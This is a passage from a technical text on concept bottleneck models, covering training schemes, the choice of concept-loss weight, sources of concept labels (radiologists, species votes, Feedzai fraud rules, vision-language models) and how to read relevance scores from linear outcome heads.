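Koh and colleagues compared the three training schemes with a standard network and a parallel multi-task network. For the birds, the errors in the table are the shares of species and concepts that were predicted incorrectly. For the knees, they are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error). Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the knee concepts to have a standard deviation of 1.

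| Model | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (λ = 0.01 for birds, 1 for knees) | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Parallel multi-task | 0.162 | not reported | 0.425 | not reported |

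On the birds, the species error rate was 4.4 percentage points lower with joint training than with sequential training, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between sequential training and the standard network. The gain probably comes from letting the answer loss change the concept values, since that is how the two schemes differ. Concept errors also fell slightly, from about 3.8 of the 112 concepts per photograph to 3.5. The two losses probably pull the concept values in the same direction more often here than in the knee example, because the species-level labels together determine the species, so correct concepts produce correct answers. The table cannot show how much of the gain came from recognising concepts better and how much from extra information in their values.

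On the knee X-rays, joint training predicted the grade no better than sequential training, and its concept error was slightly higher. Radiologists assign the grade from these same concepts, so a model that already predicts them accurately may gain little from also training them on the grade.

All three concept models had lower average error than the standard network on the knees, which suggests that concept labels can help a network learn the answer. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network there. They also analysed a simple case in which the concepts are noisy weighted sums of d input features and the answer is a noisy weighted sum of k concepts. With enough data, the error that an independent model makes beyond the unavoidable noise, divided by the same quantity for a standard model, is at most

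((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. The advantage disappears when the concepts are much noisier than the answer.

The joint model lost its lead over the independent model on birds when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds between training and testing. They cut the birds out of the photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path, and in testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network got 62.7% of species wrong, the joint and independent models both got 48.2% wrong, and the sequential model got 49.6% wrong. Some of the information that the answer loss adds to the concept values may be about the background,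 although the experiment did not test for this.

The gradient from the final prediction loss also depends on whether the head reads logits or probabilities. If it reads probabilities, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues trained joint bird models both ways with the same λ, and the species error was 0.224 with probabilities and 0.199 with logits. They suspect that converting the logits to probabilities makes the network harder to train.

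More recent comparisons show a clearer trade-off. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) compared an independently trained model with three jointly trained ones on four datasets and at two model sizes. The independent model had the lowest concept error and the least accurate answers in all eight cases. On the news dataset AG News, the smaller independent model classified 86.6% of articles correctly, compared with 90.6% to 91.0% for the joint models. The joint models also differed from it in other ways, such as their loss functions, so the training scheme may not account for the whole difference. Moreau and colleagues add that sequential training combines the drawbacks of the other two schemes, but in Koh and colleagues' knee results the sequential model tied for the lowest grade error and had the lowest concept error.

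### Choosing the concept weight

Developers usually train models with several values of λ and compare them on validation data, which they hold back from training. Koh and colleagues chose the model with the most accurate answers "while maintaining high concept accuracy". This gave λ = 1 for the knee task and λ = 0.01 for the bird task.

These weights are not comparable because the bird loss adds up 112 concept terms and the knee loss only ten. A weight of 0.01 on each term gives their average a weight of 1.12 for the birds but only 0.1 for the knees. When Koh and colleagues tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept values matched the true concepts less well, and correcting them made the grade predictions slightly worse. The type of loss and any weighting inside it also matter. In the bird data, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one on average, so the researchers gave the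 "present" labels more weight to stop the network from mostly predicting "absent".

Moreau and colleagues adjust the weight of the concept loss automatically during training. They multiply the concept loss by the running average of the answer loss divided by the running average of the concept loss. If the answer loss has averaged 0.5 and the concept loss 0.01, the multiplier is 50. With λ = 1, the two losses then contribute about equally to the total, whatever their original units. They can still affect training unequally, because a loss's effect depends on how steeply it changes.

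The choice of concept weight sometimes hardly matters. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which trains on data spread across several sites, tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Accuracy barely changed on two of the three datasets. On the third, a higher weight made the concepts slightly more accurate and put slightly less emphasis on the answer. But these weights span only a factor of four, whereas the two that Koh and colleagues tried on knee data differ by a factor of 100.

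A developer who looks only at the accuracy of the answers has a reason to choose a low weight. Let A₁ and C₁ be the answer loss and the total concept loss of the best solution for a weight λ₁, and A₂ and C₂ those of the best solution for a smaller weight λ₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

A₁ + λ₁C₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁C₂ and A₂ + λ₂C₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂C₁

Adding the inequalities gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(C₁ − C₂) ≤ 0, so C₁ ≤ C₂. The right-hand inequality then gives A₂ ≤ A₁. At the best achievable joint loss on the training data, lowering the weight therefore never raises the answer loss and never lowers the concept loss. The result can differ on new data, because concept labels sometimes help a network generalise, as they seem to on the knee data. Where they don't, choosing a model by answer accuracy favours the one whose concept quality was reduced most to improve its answers.

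This preference can affect several decisions. In the knee task, Koh and colleagues also kept the network weights from the pass through the training data that gave the lowest grade error. Balayan and colleagues chose their fraud model by how much fraud it caught and used concept quality only to break ties. Belém and colleagues instead kept every model that no other model beat on both tasks, leaving someone to judge the trade-off. They also found that some models with a heavy weight on the concepts and a low learning rate did very badly at detecting fraud.

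Requiring a minimum concept accuracy, as Koh and colleagues did, rules out the worst cases. In the bone spur example, it would catch the error at λ = 1 but not the gap between the twins at λ = 10. Parisini and colleagues found that models trained on images of simple 3D shapes had concept accuracy and answer accuracy of 1.000 at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, so a developer comparing accuracies would have had no reason to prefer the higher weight. Yet the models behaved very differently when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones.

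### CREAM and other recent models

Researchers still use the joint loss. Moreau and colleagues' basic joint model, with λ = 1 and 195 concepts, sorted news articles with pictures into four categories with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a concept layer. Others keep the two terms of the loss and add more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a term for the internal representation of each concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) adds terms that penalise a model if correcting its concepts makes its answers worse.

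Kalampalikis and colleagues use Koh and colleagues' loss unchanged in CREAM (Concept REAsoning Models), the design used in the clothing experiments described earlier. A developer chooses which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each answer, and the program removes all other connections. When only one concept in a group can be true, as with "tops" and "shoes", a softmax function makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The image-processing layers are frozen, so training with the joint loss adjusts only the layers after them.

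Kalampalikis and colleagues set λ = 1 for the clothing and bird data and tried 0.25, 0.75 and 1 on the CelebA faces, where the task was to detect a smile from seven concepts such as rosy cheeks. They ranked candidate models by answer accuracy and by concept accuracy, then averaged the two ranks so that both counted in the choice of model. The table gives answer accuracy followed by concept accuracy, in per cent. The clothing data here include three added season concepts, which give the model enough information to identify every garment from its concepts.

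| Model | Clothing (11 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) | Smiles (7 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 100 | 84.5 |
| Standard network | 92.7 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary chain | 92.0 / 97.3 | 73.8 / 80.9 | 79.3 / 79.8 |
| CREAM without side channel | 92.3 / 97.5 | 71.1 / 85.7 | 80.7 / 78.5 |
| CREAM with side channel | 92.4 / 98.1 | 72.9 / 86.8 | 80.9 / 79.9 |

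The accuracy of CREAM's answers was within about two percentage points of the standard network's on birds and higher on smiles. Its bird concepts were more accurate than the ordinary chain's but well below the 97% in Koh and colleagues' joint model, even though CREAM's λ was a hundred times higher. One possible reason is that the frozen layers discard details that no concept weight can recover. Training took about 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary chain on birds, but it took no longer on faces.

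Kalampalikis and colleagues say that a side channel consistently improves both answers and concepts. They attribute the better concepts mainly to easier training, because the network no longer has to trade concept accuracy against answer accuracy. Training can then reduce the answer loss through the side channel and leave the concept values closer to their labels. CREAM's figures fit this account, but some of the ordinary chain's do not. With a side channel, the ordinary chain's concept accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.8% on birds but fell from 96.7% to 96.1% on the clothing data with eight concepts.

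The graph has a larger effect on how the final prediction's loss can change the concepts. A missing connection carries no gradient, so the gradient from the "T-shirt" score reaches only "tops", the one concept connected to it. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on the eight-concept clothing data, where the true concepts identify only 60% of garments. Without a side channel, a model with no softmax groups, in which every concept could influence every garment, reached 90.3% accuracy. Adding the softmax groups lowered this to 67.6%, and restricting the connections from concepts to garments lowered it to about 57%, with or without the groups. Accuracy above 60% is a sign of leakage, but accuracy below 60% doesn't rule it out, because a model can use some extra information and still make enough other mistakes to stay under 60%.

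## Concept labels, and fraud detection as a worked case

The concept loss compares every concept value with a label, so every training example needs a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues trained their knee models on 21,340 x-rays with ten concepts each, which required 213,400 concept labels in addition to the grades. The bird photographs, with 112 concepts each, need about 1.3 million. Most developers don't have that many expert labels, and the substitutes they use affect what the concept values mean.

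### One label per x-ray or one per species

In the knee data, each label describes one x-ray. Two radiologists read every image for the overall grade and for joint space narrowing, and the project had a procedure for settling certain disagreements. Only one radiologist graded the bone spurs and sclerosis, so that reader's mistakes went into the training data uncorrected, though each mistake concerned one particular knee.

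The usual bird labels form a table with a row for each of 200 species and a column for each of 112 concepts. Every photograph of a species gets the same row, so the 1.3 million labels contain only 22,400 separate judgements. The labels agree with the original annotations on about 82% of image-concept pairs, which leaves about 20 conflicts per photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that in nearly two-thirds of these conflicts, the crowdworker marked a concept as present that the species label lists as absent. In the rest, the species label includes a concept that the worker did not mark. As causes, they point to hidden body parts, the workers' own mistakes, and differences of sex and plumage within a species.

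The vote also overwrites correct labels that are in the minority. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of the black tern. Most of the photographs show black underparts, but some show white ones. After the vote, a network learns to call the white underparts black, because that leads to the right species, and correctly calling them white can lead to a wrong one. The paper also applies the procedure to a hypothetical set of photographs of people, with race as a concept and occupation as the answer. If most physicians in the data were white, the model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only by misclassifying his race.

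Developers accept these costs because the vote makes the task much easier. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model on the species-level labels, it identified 72.6% of the birds and had a concept accuracy of 94.8%. With the original annotations for the same 112 concepts, the figures were 58.2% and 80.2%. Each concept accuracy measures agreement with the type of labels used in training, so the higher figure does not mean that the concepts match the pictures better. A model that reported exactly what the workers marked would score far below 94.8% on the species-level labels.

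### Labels derived from fraud rules

Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, wanted concept explanations for people who review online payments. In the system that Balayan and colleagues describe, a payment first goes through hand-written rules and then gets a risk score from a machine-learning model. The system automatically accepts the safest payments and rejects the riskiest. Fraud analysts decide the cases in between, and a list such as "suspicious email, suspicious device" is easier for them to use than a list of raw input features.

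Their network, JOEL, computes a layer of such concepts and then uses that layer to make the fraud decision. The retailer had 9.3 million past payments, about 2% of them fraudulent, but no concept labels. It had, however, recorded which rules each payment triggered. The researchers therefore wrote about 300 links between rules and concepts, and fraud specialists checked the links. For example, the researchers linked a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in the past week to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Every payment that had triggered the rule then received both labels automatically. Using an existing source of knowledge to supply approximate labels is called distant supervision.

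Balayan and colleagues trained 71 chained networks and 71 with parallel outputs. They ranked them by recall, the share of fraud caught, at a threshold that wrongly flags 3% of legitimate payments. Fourteen of the top 15 were chained. The best chained network caught 22.81% of the fraud, and the best parallel network, in twelfth place, caught 19.95%. Both figures are probably a little optimistic because they come from the data the researchers used to choose the winner. Some parallel networks predicted the concepts better but did worse on fraud.

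On the bird photographs, the parallel network was more accurate. One likely reason the fraud results differ is that the concepts come from rules written to catch fraud, so they are useful for predicting it. This also limits what the comparison can show about explanations, because a unit that predicts "one of the customer rules fired" can make a chain more accurate even if analysts would not call the customer suspicious.

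A second set of labels allowed a direct check. Three of the company's fraud analysts reviewed 1,561 payments and chose the concepts that applied to each. The first 800 payments were used for further training, the next 200 for tuning and the last 561 for testing. The table gives the AUC for each concept, which is the probability that a randomly chosen payment with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen payment without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

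| Concept | Rule-derived labels | Analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after training on their feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing or shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
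| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean reported in the paper | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

(The twelve values in each of the last two columns average 0.53 and 0.60, slightly below the means that the paper reports.)

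The network reproduced the rules well but hardly matched the analysts' judgement. The clearest case is "suspicious customer", where it scored 0.94 on the rule-derived labels and below chance on the analysts' labels. The samples may also differ, since analysts normally see only the payments that the scoring model flags as doubtful, but those are the payments that matter to an analyst reading the explanations.

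Training on the analysts' feedback raised the mean by 13.57%, and "suspicious items" rose from far below chance to 0.71. Four concepts got worse. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood these concepts differently, and suggest keeping only feedback that several analysts agree on. In a small preliminary test, the analysts' accuracy was between 0.597 and 0.636, above the required minimum of 0.5.

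After this training, the network still predicted four concepts worse than chance, including all three that describe legitimate payments. With 0.33 for "good customer history", it ranks a payment that has the concept below one that lacks it two times out of three. An analyst deciding whether to accept a payment would do better to ignore the network's score for this concept. The poor results are partly due to the rules, which were written to detect anomalies. Few of them correspond to legitimate behaviour, and only five, all rarely triggered, correspond to "suspicious delivery".

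The fraud recall and the mean AUC of 0.84 on rule-derived labels reflect none of this. Balayan and colleagues caution that a network can base its decision on concept units without using what the concepts mean.

### Mixing rule-derived and expert labels

A year later, Belém and colleagues, also at Feedzai, looked for a better way to combine many cheap labels with a few good ones. They had about 6 million payments, 14 concepts and some 1,300 payments with labels from experts. They compared three training schedules:

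- **Expert labels only.** The network trains on the 842 expert-labelled payments in the training period.
- **Two stages.** The network first trains on about 4.8 million payments with rule-derived concept labels. The researchers then freeze its hidden layers and adjust the concept layer and outcome head, using expert labels alone or a mixture.
- **Mixed from the start.** Every batch of training examples contains 10% expert-labelled payments, and the rest have rule-derived labels.

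Fraud detection was measured by recall with 5% of legitimate payments wrongly flagged, and concept prediction by mean average precision, which is 100% when the model ranks all the correct labels above all the incorrect ones.

With expert labels only, the best network caught about 15% of the fraud. After the first stage of the two-stage schedule, most networks caught over 50%, but their mean average precision on the experts' concepts was only 20% to 30%, clearly worse than with expert labels alone. The rule-derived and expert labels had little overlap, so more training on the rule-derived labels did not teach the networks the experts' labels. The second stage recovered much of the lost precision on concepts and left fraud recall about the same. When the second stage used mixed batches, the networks fell into two groups, with mean average precision of 28% to 40% and of 45% to 60%, and the better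 group had a larger share of expert labels. Using only expert labels in the second stage gave the best compromise between the two tasks. Mixing the labels from the start gave consistently decent results, but the two-stage schedule did better on both tasks.

The paper's main reported improvements are 9.26% in concept prediction and 417.8% in fraud detection, both relative to the networks trained only on expert labels. From a baseline of about 15%, a 417.8% gain would mean catching about 78% of the fraud, which is within the range of the two-stage results.

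The second figure is so large because the baseline is so weak. The company had accurate fraud labels for all 6 million payments, but the baseline used only the 842 payments that had expert concept labels. The gain therefore comes mostly from putting millions of ordinary fraud labels back into the training data. Neither Feedzai experiment included a network trained on fraud labels alone, so it is unclear whether the concept labels helped or hurt fraud detection. The 9.26% figure is the better guide to how much rule-derived labels can improve the explanations, though that result depends on finishing training with expert labels.

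Later work on online-retail fraud took the concepts out of the fraud model. In *ConceptDistil* (2022), a second network learns both to imitate an existing fraud model and to predict concepts. *DiConStruct* (2024) also explains a separate model. Its concept labels for about 5.5 million payments come from a method that starts with a small human-labelled sample. Because the explanation is trained separately, it doesn't reduce the fraud model's accuracy, but the fraud model no longer computes its decision from the concepts. The explanation is therefore only as good as the explaining network's imitation of the fraud model.

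### When concept labels are worth their cost

Labelling concepts can reduce the number of examples a developer needs. As mentioned earlier, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the knee data performed as well as a standard network trained on all of it. The sequential model used about 5,300 x-rays with ten concept labels each, while the standard network used about 21,300 with only a grade, so each set of ten concept labels replaced about three further x-rays. Koh and colleagues point out that this trade can be worthwhile in medicine, because a new example may require an invasive procedure on another patient, whereas a doctor who is already reading an image can record a few more findings with little extra effort.

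On the bird dataset, by contrast, the standard network and the joint model were more accurate than the independent and sequential models at every training set size. The joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce.

The linear analysis behind the bound given earlier shows where the saving comes from. In the same notation, with a large number n of training examples, the errors beyond the unavoidable noise are approximately

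standard model: d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n
independent model: at most (dσ_C² + kσ_Y²)/n

The standard model estimates d coefficients from answers that contain both kinds of noise, while in the independent model the noise in the answer affects only the k coefficients that lead from concepts to answer. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the bound. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and equal noise in concepts and answer, the bound is 0.505, so the concept labels roughly halve the excess error.

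In the proof, each of the independent model's two stages has its own n examples, and "noise" means real variation in a concept, which carries over to the answer. A labelling mistake doesn't carry over, because a bone spur that the radiologist overlooked still contributes to the severity of the disease.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping concept labels in the bird training data. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 91.6% and then 85.4%. But with 112 concepts, the fall to 85.4% raised the number of errors per photograph from about four to about 16.

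At 40% noise, the errors were also concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts, which had an average accuracy of 39.6%, while the rest were still at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in the low-accuracy group. Average accuracy can therefore look acceptable even when the concepts an explanation would rank highest are unreliable.

Changes to training help somewhat. Park and colleagues used an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, which raised species accuracy at 20% noise from 50.4% to 54.2%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the cross-entropy concept loss and reports much smaller drops in accuracy when 10% to 40% of labels are flipped. But random flips are a simplification, because Feedzai's rules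 produced systematic errors, which a network can learn as easily as correct labels.

### Labels written by vision-language models

Since about 2023, many developers have used vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, to write the labels. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "black wing". Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches the phrase, and LLaVA answers yes/no questions about a picture. Some developers also use a language model to write the list of concepts. Lists for birds have included "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a trackpad or mouse", which is unrelated to birds.

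*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human or otherwise known ones, using the same list of concepts for both. The comparison used images of birds, celebrity faces, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. The table gives precision (the share of "present" labels that are correct) and then recall (the share of present concepts that the model found), averaged over concepts.

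| Source of labels | Shapes3D | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, since the concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images. The good results on birds call for some caution because LLaVA's prompt began by naming the class of the image, so the model could have based its answers on the species rather than the image. The usual reference labels for these 112 concepts come from the species vote, so such answers would tend to match them.

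Models trained on machine-written labels often gave good final answers even when they predicted the concepts poorly. On Shapes3D, where the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object, one CLIP-based model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1 on the final answer. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.99. The CLIP-based model's average concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary model. On the faces, every model scored at least 0.95 on the final answer, but the concept AUC was 0.75 with human labels and between 0.32 and 0.51 with machine-written ones. Random guessing should give an AUC of about 0.5, so averages far below that are odd, and the gaps between models are safer to interpret than the absolute values.

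Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are "not yet" an accurate substitute for expert labels. Their conclusion applies to the models they tested, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They expected larger models to do better but require more computation.

Their follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), combines the two sources differently from Feedzai's method. It uses only the vision-language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents images, and not its answers. Experts label a small part of the data, and a Gaussian process for each concept extends those labels to the other images. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby labelled points and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. A linear outcome head then learns from the results. With as little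 as 1% of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than those of models that relied on machine-written labels. Experts can also use the uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts to label next.

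## Reading relevance scores from the outcome head

A relevance score measures how much each predicted concept contributed to the final prediction, which the concept predictions alone don't show. For example, a radiologist who sees "bone spur 0.9, sclerosis 0.2, joint space narrowing 0.6" beside a prediction of severe arthritis may want to know which finding counted most. A network with a linear outcome head already computes these scores in making its prediction.

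### Contributions in a linear head

For a yes/no answer, a linear head computes the score

s = b + Σⱼ wⱼĉⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of concept j and b is the bias, a constant that is the same for every input. The product wⱼĉⱼ is the concept's contribution. The contributions and the bias add up to the score exactly, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability.

Suppose the weights are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the bias is −1. The knee described above then gets these contributions:

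| Concept | Weight | Value | Contribution | Average value | Contribution relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Sclerosis | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | | 0.15 |
| Score | | | 1.3 | | 1.3 |

A score of 1.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.79. When there are several classes, the head has a separate set of weights for each. For every photograph, the bird model of Koh and colleagues multiplies each concept's value by its weight for each species. This gives 22,400 products, which a developer only has to save to use as relevance scores.

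LIME and SHAP need many runs of the model to explain one prediction. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) used 100 samples per explanation for both methods in its comparison. An exact SHAP calculation for 112 concepts would have to consider 2¹¹² sets, or about 5 × 10³³. With a linear head, this enumeration is unnecessary if SHAP replaces each missing concept with its average value c̄ⱼ, because adding concept j then changes the score by wⱼ(ĉⱼ − c̄ⱼ), no matter which other concepts are in the set. SHAP would therefore return the last column of the table.

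The comparison somewhat favors the linear head, because people usually apply LIME and SHAP to the raw input. The head's contributions are calculated from the concept values, so they don't show which pixels produced the bone spur value of 0.9.

### The reference point

Sclerosis counts in favour of severe arthritis in one column of the table and against it in another. Both figures are correct. The first compares this knee with one that has a sclerosis value of zero, and the second compares it with an average knee, which has slightly more sclerosis than this one. For any set of reference values rⱼ, the score can be written as

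s = (b + Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ) + Σⱼ wⱼ(ĉⱼ − rⱼ)

The first part is the score of the reference case. With the averages in the table, this score is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.54. The three contributions account for the rise from 0.15 to 1.3. A relevance score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the reference case.

A developer who reports the plain products wⱼĉⱼ has chosen zero as the reference, and what zero means depends on the form in which the head receives the concepts:

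| Input to the head | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|
| Probability | The concept is certainly absent |
| Logit | The concept has a probability of 0.5 |
| Standardised logit | The logit equals its average in the training data |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | The score is the lowest in the training data |

If a concept has a probability of 0.2 and a positive weight, its contribution is positive when the head takes probabilities but negative when the head takes logits, because the logit of 0.2 is −1.39.

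In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) found this difference in four trained bird models with linear heads. They calculated relevance with a method that divides a score among a layer's inputs in proportion to these products. In the independent model and in a joint model that passed probabilities to its head, only concepts predicted as present had positive relevance. In the sequential model and in a joint model without the sigmoid step, absent concepts often had positive relevance and present ones negative relevance.

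Arithmetic explains part of this. An absent concept with a logit of −5 and a weight of −0.4 adds 2 to the score, whereas a probability close to 0 adds almost nothing, whatever the weight. The arithmetic doesn't explain why present concepts would lower the correct species' score, and Furby and colleagues leave that question open.

A negative standardised logit means that a concept's logit is below its average, not that the concept is absent. This is easy to misread in the charts of *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which trains its linear head on standardised logits and labels a concept with a negative logit as "NOT" that concept. If a rare concept's logits have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, an image with a logit of −2 has a standardised value of +2, even though the concept's probability is only 0.12.

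In one example, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, and the error was traced through the contributions to the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. In a head that takes standardised logits, zero is the concept's average value, so this edit shows what the model would predict for a typical amount of the feature.

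### Differences between classes

When a model chooses among several classes, a concept can add a lot to the winning class's score without affecting which class wins. Suppose "black wings" has a weight of 3.0 for both crows and ravens. In a photograph with a concept value of 0.9, it may be listed as the top reason for "crow", but it adds 2.7 to both scores and so doesn't affect the choice between crow and raven.

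The softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. For classes a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

log(P_a / P_b) = (b_a − b_b) + Σⱼ (w_aj − w_bj)ĉⱼ

so the contribution of concept j to the choice is (w_aj − w_bj)ĉⱼ. If "curved beak" has a weight of 0.8 for crows and −0.2 for ravens, and a value of 0.9, it adds 0.9 in favour of the crow.

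The model's predictions also don't determine the sign of a feature's contribution to a single class. Subtracting 4 from the weight of "black wings" in all 200 classes leaves every probability unchanged but lowers the feature's contribution to "crow" from 2.7 to −0.9. A negative contribution from a feature that the bird plainly has, as in Furby and colleagues' models, therefore need not mean that the feature counted against the species. Such a change doesn't affect the differences between classes.

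Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, use these differences to decide how many concepts an explanation should list. They look for a minimal set of concepts whose values guarantee that the winning class scores higher than every other class, whatever values the remaining concepts take. For one satellite image of a highway, four of the seven concepts in the highway score were enough, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and "markings and lanes for traffic". Across their experiments, such sets contained about half of the concepts the model had selected.

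The same issue arises in language models. To explain a passage generated by Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions to the scores of the passage's tokens. They don't subtract its contributions to competing tokens, so a concept that raises the scores of many tokens equally can rank high even if it didn't influence which words the model chose.

### Correlated concepts

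If two concepts, such as a white breast and white underparts, always had the same value, only the sum of their weights would affect the predictions. With both values at 0.9, these three heads all add 1.8 to the score:

| Weights (breast, underparts) | Contribution of breast | Contribution of underparts |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3, −1 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The head a developer ends up with depends on the random starting weights and on any penalty on the size of the weights. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight equally. A penalty on absolute weights, which developers use to push most weights to zero, is the same for the first two heads, so small chance variations in the data can decide which concept appears in the explanation. Real concepts are rarely exact copies of each other, but the more similar they are, the less the data constrain how the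 weight is split.

### Weights that depend on the input

In an ordinary linear head, a bone spur has the same weight for every patient. The self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola lets the weights vary:

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight, or relevance, for this input. A second neural network computes the weights, so the relevances are an output of the model. The explanation of a prediction lists each concept's value and weight. The original version learned its concepts without labels, and users had to work out what each one meant from the training images that activated it most. In a model for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes and counted strongly towards "7".

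This flexibility can make the explanation uninformative. For any opaque network F and any concept h₁ that is never zero, a model with θ₁(x) = F(x)/h₁(x) and all other weights set to zero makes exactly the same predictions as F. The contributions add up to the prediction, but they attribute all of it to the first concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

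They therefore add a penalty that keeps the weights stable for similar inputs:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇ₓhᵢ(x)‖

The first term in the penalty measures how the output changes with the input. The second measures how it would change if only the concept values changed and the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference between them is Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇ₓθᵢ(x), so the penalty is small when changes in the weights have little effect on the output. On the digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On data about the risk of reoffending, the penalty made the explanations more consistent for two people whose records differed only in race. But the penalty doesn't ensure that the weights are correct, since a badly chosen set of weights may also be stable.

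The network that computes θ has access to the whole input, so two x-rays with identical concept values can receive different grades. By the reasoning that Debot and Marra apply to generated logic rules, this network is a side channel.

*FaCT* (2025) takes a similar approach to images. A class's score is a sum over concepts and image positions, with weights that depend on the input. A concept's contribution is its total over all positions, so a concept can be strongly active in part of an image that hardly affects the answer. In practice, maps of where a concept was active looked much like maps of where it contributed.

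The second network also increases memory use and training time. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, removed it and needed only about 60% as much of each. In their design, an ordinary classifier makes the prediction, and a separate branch predicts the same answer from the concepts. An extra loss term penalises disagreement between the two. With concept labels, the classifier identified 65.28% of birds correctly, slightly more than the 64.17% they measured for a concept bottleneck model. But the concept weights belong to the branch, which is only trained to agree with the classifier, so if the two disagree on a photograph, the contributions add up to the branch's answer rather than the classifier's.

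### Curved and multi-layer heads

A head can be non-linear and still provide contributions at no extra cost, provided that it adds up a separate function of each concept:
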